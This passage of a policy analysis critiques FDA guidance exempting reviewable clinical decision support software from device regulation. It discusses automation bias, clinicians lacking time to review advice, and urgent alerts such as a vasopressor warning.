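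But being able to review advice is a weak safeguard if clinicians don't do it. The fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to let clinicians do, and the FDA says only that developers may in some cases need to test whether users can do this. In experiments, clinicians often skipped explanations or followed wrong advice despite them. *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a DocNotes blog post, similarly criticizes the new guidance because explanations will vary in quality and automation bias is real. Article 14 mentions automation bias, but the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough.

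The FDA's treatment of urgency also overlooks a common situation, in which a decision is not urgent for the patient but the clinician has only two minutes to make it. Software that helps a cardiologist through a long list of non-urgent laboratory results could qualify as reviewable even if she never has time to review its advice. Developers could reduce this problem by timing ordinary users, at their normal workload, as they check advice that is sometimes wrong.

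The FDA's rule may discourage explanations where a mistake would be most dangerous, because they can't exempt an urgent tool from device regulation. It may also delay useful alerts by subjecting them to that regulation. But it seems safer to make the manufacturer show that the vasopressor alert works than to exempt it because the anaesthesiologist could, in principle, read the reasons in under a minute while treating the patient. It also seems safer to require a short warning about doubtful inputs. The FDA already recommends such a warning for exempt software, and it would be at least as useful on a device that gives the anaesthesiologist only a minute to respond.
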